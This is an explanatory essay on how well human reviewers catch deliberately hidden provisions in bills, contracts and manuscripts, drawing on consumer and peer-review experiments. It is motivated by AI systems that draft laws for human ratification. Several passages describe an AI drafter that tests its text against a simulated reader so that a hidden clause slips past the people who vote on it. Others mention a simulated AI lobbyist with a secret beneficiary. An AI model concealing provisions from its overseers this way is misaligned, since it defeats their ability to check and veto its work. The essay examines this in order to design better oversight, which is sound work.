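# Testing whether human reviewers catch hidden provisions planted by capable drafters

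## What a hidden-provision test is

A hidden-provision test measures whether the people who must approve a document can find a part of it whose effect the drafter wants them to overlook or misread. The experimenters, or a drafter working for them, plant the provision, so they know where it is and can count how many reviewers find it. Researchers have run similar tests on consumer contracts, scientific manuscripts and computer code. The same question arises for laws and policies because AI systems have begun to draft them, while people still vote on whether they take effect.

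### The water-authority bill

Imagine a water authority that puts a 40-page bill to a panel of twelve residents. This is a ratifying panel, meaning it can accept or reject the bill but did not write it and cannot amend it. Most of the bill is welcome, including money to repair leaking mains, a hardship fund for households behind on their payments, and a drought plan. Page 31 gives the authority's administrator special powers in an emergency, including the power to ration water and sign contracts without competing bids. These powers lapse after 90 days unless the authority's elected board votes to extend them.

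The hidden provision is on page 3, among two dozen definitions. It defines "emergency" as a drought, a contamination or a failure of supply, and also as any period for which the administrator certifies that such an event may recur. Each certificate starts a new emergency with its own 90 days, so the administrator can renew the powers indefinitely without a board vote. The drafter's one-page summary, which comes with the bill, describes "time-limited emergency powers, with a board vote on any extension", which is accurate if page 31 is read alone.

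Any test of this kind needs four parts. The first is a drafter, the person or AI system that writes the document. The second is the document itself, with an answer key in which the experimenters record what they planted, where, and what it does. The third is a group of reviewers, here the twelve residents. The fourth is a decision to accept or reject the document, which must have consequences.

The test has an answer key, which real legislation lacks. Scandals bring some buried clauses to light, but others are never found, so nobody can work out from history alone what share reviewers miss. The key also has to record how much of the intended harm survives the disguise (the retained effect), since a drafter can make any clause hard to spot by making it do almost nothing. Reviewers also have to accept or reject the bill, because they would lose nothing by marking many passages if marking suspicious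 ones were their only task. Residents who reject the water bill, for example, also lose the hardship fund.

### Four ways a provision escapes notice

If the panel approves the bill, it may be because nobody read page 3. Definitions look routine, and page 31 seems to explain the powers in full. Length and deadlines also help the drafter. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier complain in *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023) that omnibus bills, which run to thousands of pages and come to a vote under deadline, have been used to pass provisions that later surprised the legislators who voted for them.

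The residents may instead have read the definition without understanding its effect. They would have had to connect page 3 with page 31, and neither page is alarming by itself. Sanders and Schneier describe a real bill, proposed in Massachusetts in 2013, whose effect differed from its apparent purpose. It restricted the commercial use of school pupils' data, which appealed to education advocates who cared about privacy. According to Sanders and Schneier, Microsoft's lobbyists were behind the bill and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. A supporter could have read the whole bill without realizing how it would affect the market.

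Sometimes a drafter hides a change by leaving something out. Say the old water law required the administrator to publish accounts after each emergency, and the new bill replaces that law without carrying the duty over. A resident who checks all 40 pages line by line will find no bad clause. A definition can have the same effect if it omits something. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, gives an example from a person who works with the House Office of Legislative Counsel, the lawyers who prepare bills for the US House of Representatives. A bill that defines a state as one of the 50 states can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. The source described this as a typical drafting error and did not suggest it was deliberate, but a reviewer would face the same difficulty if it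 were.

Finally, the residents may have seen the clause, understood it, and voted yes because they wanted the hardship fund. Several measures put to one yes-or-no vote form a bundle, which lets a drafter get a bad clause passed by combining it with good ones. Sanders and Schneier think this is the deeper problem with omnibus budgets. Legislators have to pass some budget, so they can do little to resist any single provision in it.

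The panel votes the same way in all four cases, but the remedies are very different. More reading time might help a panel that skipped page 3, but it wouldn't help one that disliked the clause and accepted the deal anyway. A test that records only the vote could therefore lead reformers to choose the wrong remedy. Experimenters can tell the cases apart by asking the panel a few questions after it votes.

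| Why the provision got through | What to ask the reviewers | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| They did not read it | Which pages did you open? Is this sentence from the bill or not? | More time, shorter bills, dividing up the pages |
| They did not understand its effect | Could the administrator keep these powers for a year without a board vote? | Legal expertise, worked cases, cross-references |
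| The drafter left something out | Which duties in the old law are missing from the new one? | Comparison with the old law, a checklist drawn up beforehand |
| They accepted it for the sake of the rest | Would you have kept this clause if you could have voted on it separately? | Separate votes, a right to send the bill back |

### Counting what reviewers catch

The detection rate is the share of planted provisions that reviewers flag. It is easy to inflate, since a resident who marks every clause in the water bill gets a detection rate of 100 per cent without distinguishing planted provisions from harmless ones. A test must therefore also report the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless provisions, or of clean documents, that reviewers flag. This rate depends heavily on whether it is counted by provision or by document, because a reviewer of a 40-page bill has a hundred or more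 chances to wrongly flag a clause but only one chance to wrongly flag the bill as a whole.

Prevalence is the share of reviewed documents that contain a hidden provision, and it affects how often a reviewer's warning is right. If reviewers flag 80 per cent of doctored bills and 10 per cent of clean ones, and 20 of 1,000 bills are doctored, they will flag 16 doctored bills and 98 clean ones, so about one warning in seven is right. If half the bills are doctored, they will flag 400 doctored bills and 50 clean ones, so eight warnings in nine are right. Experiments tend to use high prevalence because each doctored document provides data on whether reviewers catch hidden provisions. In ordinary use, reviewers might go months without seeing a doctored document, and their attention may lapse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight of AI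 systems, that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring.

A reviewer can also notice a planted clause without understanding it, or understand it without voting against the bill. One resident may underline the definition of "emergency" and write "vague" in the margin, while another explains to the panel that the administrator could keep certifying new emergencies indefinitely. The first has noticed the clause and the second has understood it, but neither has yet voted against the bill. If, to use invented figures, 80 per cent of reviewers notice a planted clause, half of those understand it, and half of those who understand it vote no because of it, then only 20 per cent of all reviewers do all three. A study that reported only the 80 per cent would make the panel look far safer than it is.

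Rejections can also be misleading. Some residents will reject the water bill because they distrust the authority or dislike the charges, and they would have rejected an honest version too. To account for this, testers give a comparable panel the same bill with an ordinary definition of "emergency". Only the extra rejections of the doctored version count as evidence that the panel caught the hidden provision.

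Gaube and colleagues break oversight into much the same steps, though they have in mind people who supervise a working AI system, such as radiologists checking its readings of scans. They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer searches for cues in a noisy stream. A cue must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must then be able and willing to act, and a workable action must exist. The four ways of escaping notice fit this scheme fairly well. An omission makes the cue unavailable in the text, an unread page is a failure of detection, and a misunderstood definition is a failure of interpretation. A bundle limits action, because the panel can only reject the whole bill, and that may do more harm than the clause would.

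### Why a veto depends on detection

The worry about AI drafters goes back at least to an essay by Sanders and Schneier, both then affiliates of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which publicised it in March 2023. The essay was about microlegislation, the political scientist Amy McKay's term for small pieces of proposed law that serve narrow interests. Sanders and Schneier imagined a system that would generate huge numbers of possible amendments, predict whether a human reader would recognise each one as substantive, estimate what each is worth to a client, and plan how to get the best one passed. The prediction step matters most here. Language models already summarise long documents in ways that match what people expect, so a model's summary could stand in for the human reader. A legislator would probably miss the point of an amendment if the summary missed it.

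Ordinary drafting errors occur wherever the drafter happens to slip. A drafter who can rehearse against a simulated reader will discard every version in which the reader catches the hidden provision and submit one in which it goes unnoticed. Reviewers who do well on accidental errors may do much worse against such a drafter, so a test has to measure how well they catch deliberately hidden provisions. The 2023 paper described this use of AI by lobbyists as hypothetical and predicted that human lobbyists would remain in charge of it.

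*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a related worry. It argues that states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to write, interpret and enforce the laws, and at each stage someone could object or refuse. If AI systems take over that work, the formal vote may survive while politicians only "ostensibly make the decisions", relying on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the law currently is. The paper adds that human review of such a system might itself have to depend on more AI. In this account, complexity and the pull of efficiency are enough to cause the problem without anyone hiding anything, whereas Sanders and Schneier describe deliberate concealment on behalf of a client. The wider scenario is disputed, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques its mechanisms, but the narrower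 point about voting does not depend on that scenario.

People who help write a law can shape it in many places, but people who hold only a veto can only reject it, and they will do so only if they see something to object to. The drafter decides what there is to see by choosing the text. Even a firmly guaranteed veto is useless against a clause the panel cannot detect. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it, and a panel that ratifies what it cannot understand would be a clear case.

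Repeated attempts make it more likely that a hidden provision gets past even a strong panel. If a panel stops 90 per cent of hidden provisions and the drafter plants one in each of ten bills, the probability that at least one gets through is about 65 per cent, assuming the panel's chances are independent from bill to bill.

One good reply is that the people who vote have never read everything and do not have to, because staff lawyers, opponents and journalists read for them. Sanders and Schneier themselves say that it is neither realistic nor necessary for each legislator to read and understand every bill. That is right, but someone still has to do it, and has to speak up before the vote or while repeal is still easy. Another good reply is that a drafter caught once may lose the panel's trust for good, in which case even a modest detection rate would discourage the attempt. This argument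 is strong for a lobbyist with a reputation to protect, but weaker where reviewers cannot tell a trick from a mistake, since the drafter can apologise for the definition on page 3 and try again elsewhere.

In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a bill that spared residents the cost of replacing a stolen water meter. Six days later, its chief sponsor revealed that AI had drafted it, according to Raconteur's *What happens when AI writes our laws*. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* counts a Brazilian municipality's law of that year as the first known to be written by AI. Nothing suggests that the Porto Alegre bill contained a hidden provision. In the United States, the Transportation Department's general counsel said that its plan to write rules with AI aimed for rules that were "good enough", according to meeting notes obtained by ProPublica.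 *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) adds that the Treasury has reported a tool that can draft regulatory documents.

Congress has not gone as far. The Next Web, citing Politico, found no entirely AI-written bill that had reached a vote in either chamber. But AI-drafted bills do reach the House's drafting office, and one adviser to the office said that fixing them takes longer than writing them from scratch. The office had 78 attorneys and received 23,239 requests in the first 13 months of the current Congress. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state legislator, told McQue in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that language that lobbyists drafted with AI could enter a bill without a lawyer reviewing it, though she knew of no instance. She also worried that an AI company might tilt its model's drafts towards its own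 policy interests. Even the legislator who asked for such a draft would not know of its hidden purpose.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to combine an AI drafter, a planted provision and a human panel with a binding vote. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv in autumn 2026, limited to papers since 2025, found none. The searches did not cover PubMed or the wider web, so such a study could exist. Several experiments include some of these elements.

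*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an experiment whose drafting stage resembles that of a hidden-provision test. In this experiment with human participants, an AI system writes a policy and revises it in response to representatives' opinions, usually shifting at least one priority by ten percentage points or more. The system's instructions forbid it to deceive or manipulate the participants. This is a sensible protection, but a hidden-provision test has to provoke that behaviour, so anyone who runs the full test will have to justify the deception to an ethics board.

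In *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), one language model plays every character in an assembly that drafts and votes on a constitution for AI agents. In some sessions one character, the "Hegemon", works against the rest. Forty sessions produced 627 clauses with a recorded vote on each, but only the model's characters voted. *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024) tests a simulated AI lobbyist with a secret beneficiary against an AI critic, also with no human panel.

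Other studies use human readers but don't plant a hidden provision. *AI-Voyager* (2026) recruited 24 participants to interpret real AI bills with an AI system's help, then hid the AI and gave them seven minutes to answer five questions about a bill aloud. This is a reasonable way to find out what readers have understood. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants voted on proposals such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, then saw a simulated result that always went against them. Each proposal was one sentence long, which left almost no room to hide a provision.

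Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested to McQue that trained people and language models should both look for errors in draft legislation, so that their results can be compared. If provisions were planted in the drafts, the results could be scored against a known list. To be a hidden-provision test, the exercise would also need a vote on the draft and a drafter trying to win that vote.

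## Hidden clauses in consumer contracts

Researchers can use consumer contracts to run part of a hidden-provision test at low cost. They invent a website, write terms that include a clause nobody would want, and count how many people sign up anyway.

### The NameDrop experiments

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The students came from a large communication class at a university in the eastern United States, according to Sophos News (2016), and believed they were helping to evaluate a new site before its launch. The sign-up process included a privacy policy and terms of service, both modelled on those of real networks. Students could skip the privacy policy by choosing "quick join", but all of them were shown the terms of service.

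The terms contained two planted clauses. One let NameDrop share any user's data with third parties, including the US National Security Agency, and warned that this could affect the user's chances of getting a job, a bank loan or a university place. The other made users give up their first-born child as payment. UConn Today's *The Privacy Paradox* reports that this obligation ran until 2050 for users who had no children yet.

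About three-quarters of the students skipped the privacy policy. All the students were shown the terms of service, which take 15 to 17 minutes to read, but they spent an average of 51 seconds on them, with a median of 14 seconds. At 280 words a minute, the faster of the reading speeds the researchers assumed, 14 seconds is enough to read about 65 of the document's 4,316 words, as counted by International Business Times. Ninety-three per cent accepted the terms, and 98 per cent missed the planted clauses.

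Students in a hurry might be unusually careless, while older people tell pollsters that they worry about privacy and read policies. In *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) therefore repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, recruited through a paid survey panel in 2017. They replaced the demand for a first-born child, which made less sense for this group, with a demand for a kidney. Users had to have the surgery within six months and pay for it, and anyone without a kidney to spare would owe a hand, a foot, an eyeball or something similar. This time the researchers put the data-sharing clause in the privacy policy, along with a new clause that let NameDrop switch on a user's camera or microphone without notice.

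| | Students | Adults aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 543 | 500 |
| Skipped the privacy policy | 74% | 77.6% |
| Time on the privacy policy, among those who opened it | 73 seconds on average, median 14 | 70 seconds on average, median 24 |
| Time on the terms of service | 51 seconds on average, median 14 | 81 seconds on average, median 32 |
| Accepted the privacy policy | 97% | 91.4% |
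| Accepted the terms of service | 93% | 83.4% |
| Mentioned the most extreme clause | 9 people (first-born child) | 4 people (kidney) |

The older group did slightly better on most of these measures, but the overall result is the same. Only one of the 500 mentioned the camera clause and none mentioned the NSA, which is unsurprising because 388 of them never opened the document containing both.

### What counts as missing a clause

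In these experiments, participants counted as missing a clause if they did not mention it. In the follow-up, participants accepted or rejected the documents and then described any concerns they had, and coders searched the answers for the planted clauses. Someone who saw the kidney clause, took it for a joke and wrote nothing would count as having missed it. The short reading times suggest that few people did this, but the 98 per cent is still best read as an upper limit on the share who failed to notice. An open question does not reveal that anything was planted, so a tester could ask it first and then ask directly about the clause.

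The rejections are harder to interpret. In the follow-up, 83 people rejected the terms of service but only four mentioned the kidney, so at least 79 refused without giving it as a concern. Those who refused did not spend noticeably longer on the terms than those who accepted. Among the students, decliners spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than the rest, so some of them may have refused because of what they read. The follow-up had no comparison group with ordinary terms, so nobody can tell how many refusals the kidney clause caused. Of the 500 people, 146 voiced some concern about the documents, so counting every complaint as a detection would have made the group look far more vigilant than it was.

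Refusing also brought neither penalty nor benefit, since participants went on to the next part of the survey whichever button they pressed. The researchers had also told them they could delete their accounts afterwards. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch acknowledge that people who knew they were in a university study may have trusted the documents more than usual, but reply that trust can affect real sign-ups too, for example when it comes through friends or colleagues.

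### Real customers

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) provides better evidence on that point because it tracked people who did not know they were in a study. It followed the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those who opened it read only a small part. These shoppers were looking at products they might pay for, yet they opened the terms even less often than the NameDrop participants did, so the neglect in the NameDrop experiments was not an artefact of trust in a university. But nobody had planted anything in the licences, so the data cannot show what a reader would have noticed.

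Bakos and his colleagues wanted to test the informed-minority hypothesis from the economics of contracts. It holds that a few careful buyers protect everyone else, because a seller in a competitive market would rather offer fair terms than lose those buyers. Most buyers don't have to read the terms for this to work, but enough must read them that the seller would notice losing their business, and one or two in 1,000 is probably too few.

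Companies have occasionally planted clauses that offer a prize to whoever finds them. Ian Ayres and Alan Schwartz recount in *The No-Reading Problem* (2014) that PC Pitstop, a software firm, put an offer of possible "financial compensation" in its licence agreement. Four months passed before a user noticed it and collected $1,000. The travel-insurance site Squaremouth ran a similar contest in February 2019, with a $10,000 prize, and expected it to last a year. According to Squaremouth (2019), Donelan Andrews, a teacher of consumer economics, won it in 23 hours, by which time the company had sold 73 policies. WCCQ reports that the offer was on page seven of a document of nearly 4,000 words, under the title "Pays to Read".

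The contest stopped at the first claim, so one in 73 is a very uncertain estimate of the share of customers who read the policy. If each buyer had the same independent chance of finding the offer and claiming it, a first claim from the 73rd buyer would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a rate anywhere from about one in 2,900 to one in 20. The true range is wider still, because people who bought late in the 23 hours had hardly any time to read. Andrews was also an unusual customer, since she says she reads every contract and teaches her students to do so, according to Insurance Journal's *How Reading the Fine Print in Insurance Policy Paid Off for Teacher* (2019).

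### Whether not reading is a mistake

Many people who skip these documents may be making a sensible choice. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor quoted by the New York Times editorial board, calls it "preposterous" to expect anyone to read terms of service and says companies write them to discourage reading. The Berkman Klein Center's *What Happens When You Click 'Agree'?* (2021) reproduces his remarks. A customer who dislikes a clause can only accept it or go without the service, and a rival service may have much the same terms.

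Reading every contract takes a lot of time. NameDrop's two documents would have taken the students about 45 minutes. At that rate, if one website in 100 had a clause bad enough to make a reader walk away (an invented figure), a person who read everything would spend 75 hours, or about two working weeks, for each bad clause avoided. Unless such clauses do serious harm, that is a poor use of time. Courts also offer some protection against the most outrageous ones. Sophos News pointed out that nobody could legally enforce the first-born clause, so the students who ignored it had lost nothing.

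This reasoning is a good defence of the individual customer, but it does not make the arrangement safe. If every customer reasons this way, the informed minority that was supposed to restrain sellers disappears, and a seller can put nearly anything lawful into the terms. AI tools that review contracts might reduce the effort of reading them, but effort is not the only reason people stay uninformed.

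In *Privacy and Information Avoidance* (2022), Dan Svirsky offered people a 50-cent bonus for sharing their Facebook data. When they saw the trade-off plainly, about 64 per cent refused to share. When they had to click to find out whether keeping their data private would cost them the bonus, only about 40 per cent refused, although the click was free and took a moment. Some apparently preferred to take the money without finding out. The effort of reading cannot explain this behaviour, because there was almost nothing to read.

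### A panel that is paid to read

The residents who review the water-authority bill have a duty to read it, unlike someone joining a social network. Reading is also much more worthwhile for them because their panel can veto the bill for everyone, while a customer who rejects NameDrop's terms changes nothing for other users.

How far the consumer results carry over depends on whether people failed to read the clauses or read them and failed to recognise what they did. The detection rate is the share of reviewers who read the planted passage multiplied by the share of those readers who recognise what it does. In the student experiment, this rate was about 2 per cent for each clause, if mentioning a clause counts as detecting it. That could mean that 2 per cent of the students read the clause and all of them recognised what it did, or that 20 per cent read it and one in ten of them did so.

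The reading times and the wording both indicate that low *r* explains why participants missed the kidney clause. It was labelled "organ-assignment clause" and described the surgery in plain English, so anyone who reached it and was paying attention would have understood it. By contrast, a resident can read every word of the water bill's definition of "emergency" and see nothing wrong. If a panel reads the whole bill, *r* is close to 1 and its detection rate is roughly *d*. The NameDrop experiments give almost no information about *d* for a disguised clause. They therefore don't justify predicting that 98 per cent of a paid panel will miss the definition, or that the panel will catch it because paid readers would surely catch a demand for a kidney.

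The follow-up provides weak evidence that people can miss a hidden clause even when they spend longer reading. Of its participants, 37 kept the terms of service open for five minutes or more, but only four participants overall mentioned the kidney, so at least 33 of those 37 did not. However, even at 300 words a minute, a person would read less than a third of the document in five minutes, and some of the 37 may have left the page open while doing something else.

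Payment alone may not bring *r* close to 1. The older NameDrop participants were also paid, but for completing a survey, which they could finish fastest by skipping the documents. Putting the text on the screen helps somewhat. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment by Nili Steinfeld in which almost 80 per cent of the people who got only a link to a privacy statement agreed without opening it. Those who had the 451-word statement in front of them looked at it for close to a minute, but reading it at ordinary speeds takes between one and a half and just over two and a half minutes.

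Asking the residents whether they read the bill is not enough to establish that they did. In another part of the same survey, the older adults claimed to have spent more than 16 minutes on average on Facebook's privacy policy when they signed up, but those who opened NameDrop's policy spent 70 seconds on it. Testers should record which pages each resident opens and for how long. At 300 words a page and the reading speeds used for NameDrop, the 40-page bill would take between 40 and 70 minutes to read once, so a resident who finishes in ten minutes has not reviewed it.

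As a second check, testers could add an odd but harmless clause, such as a requirement that the authority paint its pumps green, and ask residents about it after the vote. Residents who don't remember the green pumps probably skipped that page. Those who remember them but cannot say how long an emergency may last more likely read the bill without understanding it. The clause has to be only mildly odd, since one as shocking as the kidney demand would make the whole panel more alert and raise its detection rate for everything else.

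A shorter document can make it easier to separate failing to read a clause from failing to understand it. In *The Challenges and Impact of Privacy Policy Comprehension* (2020), researchers showed participants a brief privacy policy on the welcome page of an invented network and varied the threats it contained. The study is related to research on simplified disclosures and on sellers who misdescribe their terms. Its design suits a test of understanding, but it removes the length that helps a drafter hide a clause in a real bill.

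A panel also gains more from one careful reader than a market does. Andrews's careful reading won her a prize but didn't protect the other policyholders, whereas a resident who spots the definition can explain it to the other eleven before they vote. If each of the twelve residents independently had a 2 per cent chance of noticing it, there would be about a 22 per cent chance that at least one would. At 30 per cent each, that chance rises to nearly 99 per cent. The real chances would be lower for a well-disguised clause, because whatever misleads one resident tends to mislead the others.

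People can also put in less effort when they read as a group. A resident who assumes that eleven others are reading closely has a reason to skim, much like a shopper who counts on the informed minority. Svirsky's result suggests that a resident who badly wants the hardship fund may also prefer not to look too closely at the definitions, and paying residents for their reading time does not change that. Testers could assign each resident particular pages to explain to the rest, so that nobody can leave all the reading to others.

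## Expert reviewers and planted errors

Few people in the NameDrop experiments read far enough to reach the planted clauses, so the results show little about what a careful reader would recognise. Experiments at medical journals are a closer test. Since the 1990s, researchers have sent papers containing deliberate errors to some of the journals' peer reviewers, the specialists who read a manuscript and advise the editor whether to publish it.

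### What the reviewers found

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues invented a clinical trial in which propranolol, a heart drug, seemed to relieve migraine. They put 10 major and 13 minor errors into the manuscript and sent it to 262 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. On average, the 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors. Sixty-eight per cent of them did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

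Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, took a paper already accepted by a general medical journal and introduced eight weaknesses. They approached 420 reviewers and received 221 reports, which mentioned an average of two of the eight.

In the largest experiment, reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, examined three papers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, made these papers from published reports of randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each paper. Their 2008 paper, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, used the same experiment to examine which errors reviewers caught. According to *Keep calm and carry on*,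 an article on failures of peer review, between 418 and 522 of the 607 reviewers examined each paper.

| | Baxt and colleagues | Godlee, Gale and Martyn | Schroter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 203 | 221 | 418 to 522 for each of three papers |
| Planted errors | 10 major, 13 minor | 8 weaknesses | 9 major, 5 minor in each paper |
| Average found | About 3.4 of the 10 major errors | 2 of 8 | 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the 9 major errors |
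| Recommendations | 15 accept, 67 revise, 117 reject | Blinded reviewers had half the odds of recommending rejection | 76% of untrained reviewers rejected the second paper |
| Attempted remedy | None | Hiding authors' names and requiring signed reports did not help detection | Training added about one error, and the gain faded |

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, reports that untrained reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent an average of 109 minutes on a review, and trained reviewers spent 117. Reviewers who spent nearly two hours on a paper had probably read most of it, so the low scores mainly reflect a failure to recognise errors or to report them.

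Reviewers were best at spotting biased randomisation, which lets something other than chance influence who gets a treatment, and particularly poor at spotting errors about the study's context. Those errors may have been harder to see because the papers lay outside the reviewers' own fields. Residents judging a water bill would have the same difficulty if they knew little about procurement or emergency law.

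Readers do even worse when they have to compare two parts of a document. In *Difficulty in Detecting Discrepancies in a Clinical Trial Report*, Cole and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to search the tables and figures of a published article for pairs of statements or results that could not both be true. Readers typically missed 95 per cent of the 39 discrepancies, a result also reported in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*. Nobody had planted these errors, and the list of 39 was compiled from what the readers found, so the article may contain others. The water bill also requires readers to compare two passages, on pages 3 and 31, but the task is harder in one respect because those passages do not contradict each other.

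### Rejecting a paper without finding every error

A reviewer can score low without being fooled by the errors. One participant in a *BMJ* test with eight planted errors described his review in a letter to Times Higher Education. He had listed three fatal flaws, told the editors the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if they wanted more comments. He had done what the journal needed, but he scored only three out of eight. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper.

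Early stopping cannot explain all the missed errors, however. In the Baxt experiment, the 117 reviewers who recommended rejection found 39 per cent of the major errors, while the 15 who recommended acceptance found only 17 per cent. A decision to reject the paper cannot explain why the second group missed so many. Schroter and colleagues report the same pattern in the *BMJ* trial, where more than 60 per cent of reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who did not reject it.

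Reviewers of a bill with one hidden provision have fewer chances to find a problem than reviewers of these papers did. Suppose a reviewer has an independent 30 per cent chance of spotting each error. The chance of finding at least one of nine errors is then 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if there is only one error. High rejection rates for papers full of mistakes are therefore weak evidence that reviewers would catch one bad definition in an otherwise sound bill.

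The independence assumption is also too generous, because some reviewers are much better than others. If reviewers of the first *BMJ* paper had been equally able and had caught errors independently, the standard deviation in the number they caught would have been at most about 1.4. It was 1.9, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Callaham and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability of Editors' Subjective Quality Ratings of Peer Reviews of Manuscripts*, found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as poorly rated reviewers. How often reviewers recommended acceptance was a poor guide to their ability to find flaws. A panel should therefore choose reviewers for their record on documents with known flaws rather than their reputation for severity.

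Reviewers may also check a paper less carefully when they welcome its conclusion. In *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, Emerson and colleagues (2010) gave 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a trial report that differed only in whether the treatment appeared to work. Reviewers recommended publishing the positive version 97 per cent of the time and the other version 80 per cent. They also found fewer errors in the positive version and gave its methods higher marks, as EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) notes, although the methods sections were identical. Residents who welcome the hardship fund in the water bill could similarly be less likely to notice a bad clause.

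### Training and blinding

The *BMJ* trial compared reviewers who attended a full-day workshop on appraising trials, reviewers who were given similar material to study at home, and reviewers who had no training. On the next paper, the home-study group found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13, so even the best group missed about two-thirds of them. About six months later, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

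The training had a more lasting effect on reviewers' recommendations. Ninety-two per cent of the home-study group rejected the second paper, against 76 per cent of the untrained group. On the third paper the figures were 91 and 74 per cent, although the advantage in finding errors had faded by then. Training may have made reviewers more severe. This cannot be determined from the experiment, because every paper deserved rejection and false alarms could not be measured. If a workshop only made residents on a panel reject more bills, they would block good bills along with bad ones.

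Later reviews of the evidence are only slightly more encouraging. Cochrane, a network that reviews health research, examined 10 studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. The 2016 meta-analysis pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though results varied considerably between trials. All of these programmes were short, so longer training could help more. Schroter and colleagues point to observational evidence that people with extended training in epidemiology and statistics write better reviews.

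In Godlee, Gale and Martyn's trial, neither hiding the authors' identities from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports helped them find weaknesses. Reviewers who were not told who the authors were were less likely to recommend rejection, but that estimate was imprecise. This is weak evidence against a ratifying panel relying on anonymity to catch hidden provisions. Hiding the drafter's name could prevent favouritism without making a clause easier to understand.

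The trial also included reviewers who did not know they were in a study. The researchers found no significant differences between them and the reviewers who knew, so awareness of the study apparently did not make poor reviewers good. Telling reviewers to search for one kind of flaw, as experimenters have done with code reviewers and security bugs, is a stronger form of help than telling them they are in a study.

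Much of this evidence is decades old. More recently, a 2017 pilot trial used similar manuscripts to teach medical residents, and researchers have begun giving papers with planted errors to AI systems. Kevin Boudreau, an economist at Northeastern University, wrote in a chapter revised in January 2026 that peer review has had only "limited causal investigation". *The present and future of peer review* (2025) adds that reviewers may behave differently in experiments, particularly when they know they are taking part.

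### People miss more when targets are rare

The journal experiments also used worse papers than *BMJ* reviewers would usually see. People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated the effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. They asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage by X-ray. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. The share missed rose to 16 per cent when one image in ten contained a tool, and to 30 per cent when one in 100 did.

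The likely explanation is that rarity changes both when searchers stop looking and how they judge doubtful objects. If half the images contain a tool, someone who stops too soon will often be wrong and will learn to slow down. If only one in 100 does, answering "nothing here" is right 99 times out of 100, even for someone who barely looks, so searchers speed up and sometimes stop before reaching the tool. They also want stronger evidence before reporting a doubtful object, because a shape that might be a wrench is probably something else if wrenches almost never appear. The result is more misses but fewer false alarms.

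Experienced professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread the images over nine months so that cancer remained rare among the cases the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

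Some experiments suggest the problem is smaller. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people change an answer they had just given and found that most of the effect disappeared. Many of the misses in their task had been hasty button presses. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then used harder images and found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the prevalence of abnormalities in chest images between 2 and 28 per cent and found no significant effect on readers' overall accuracy. They measured how well readers could tell normal images from abnormal ones, which can stay the same even when readers demand more evidence before reporting a problem.

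Reading a bill is very different from glancing at hundreds of images. Sorting emails is somewhat closer. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, had people sort messages of which 1, 5 or 20 per cent were malicious, and found that people handled attacks worse when they were rare. But an email takes seconds to judge, while residents can spend an hour on a bill and then discuss it. The size of the effect for legislation is therefore unknown, though a reviewer who has read 50 honest bills has an obvious reason to hurry through the next one.

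### Detection in a test and in service

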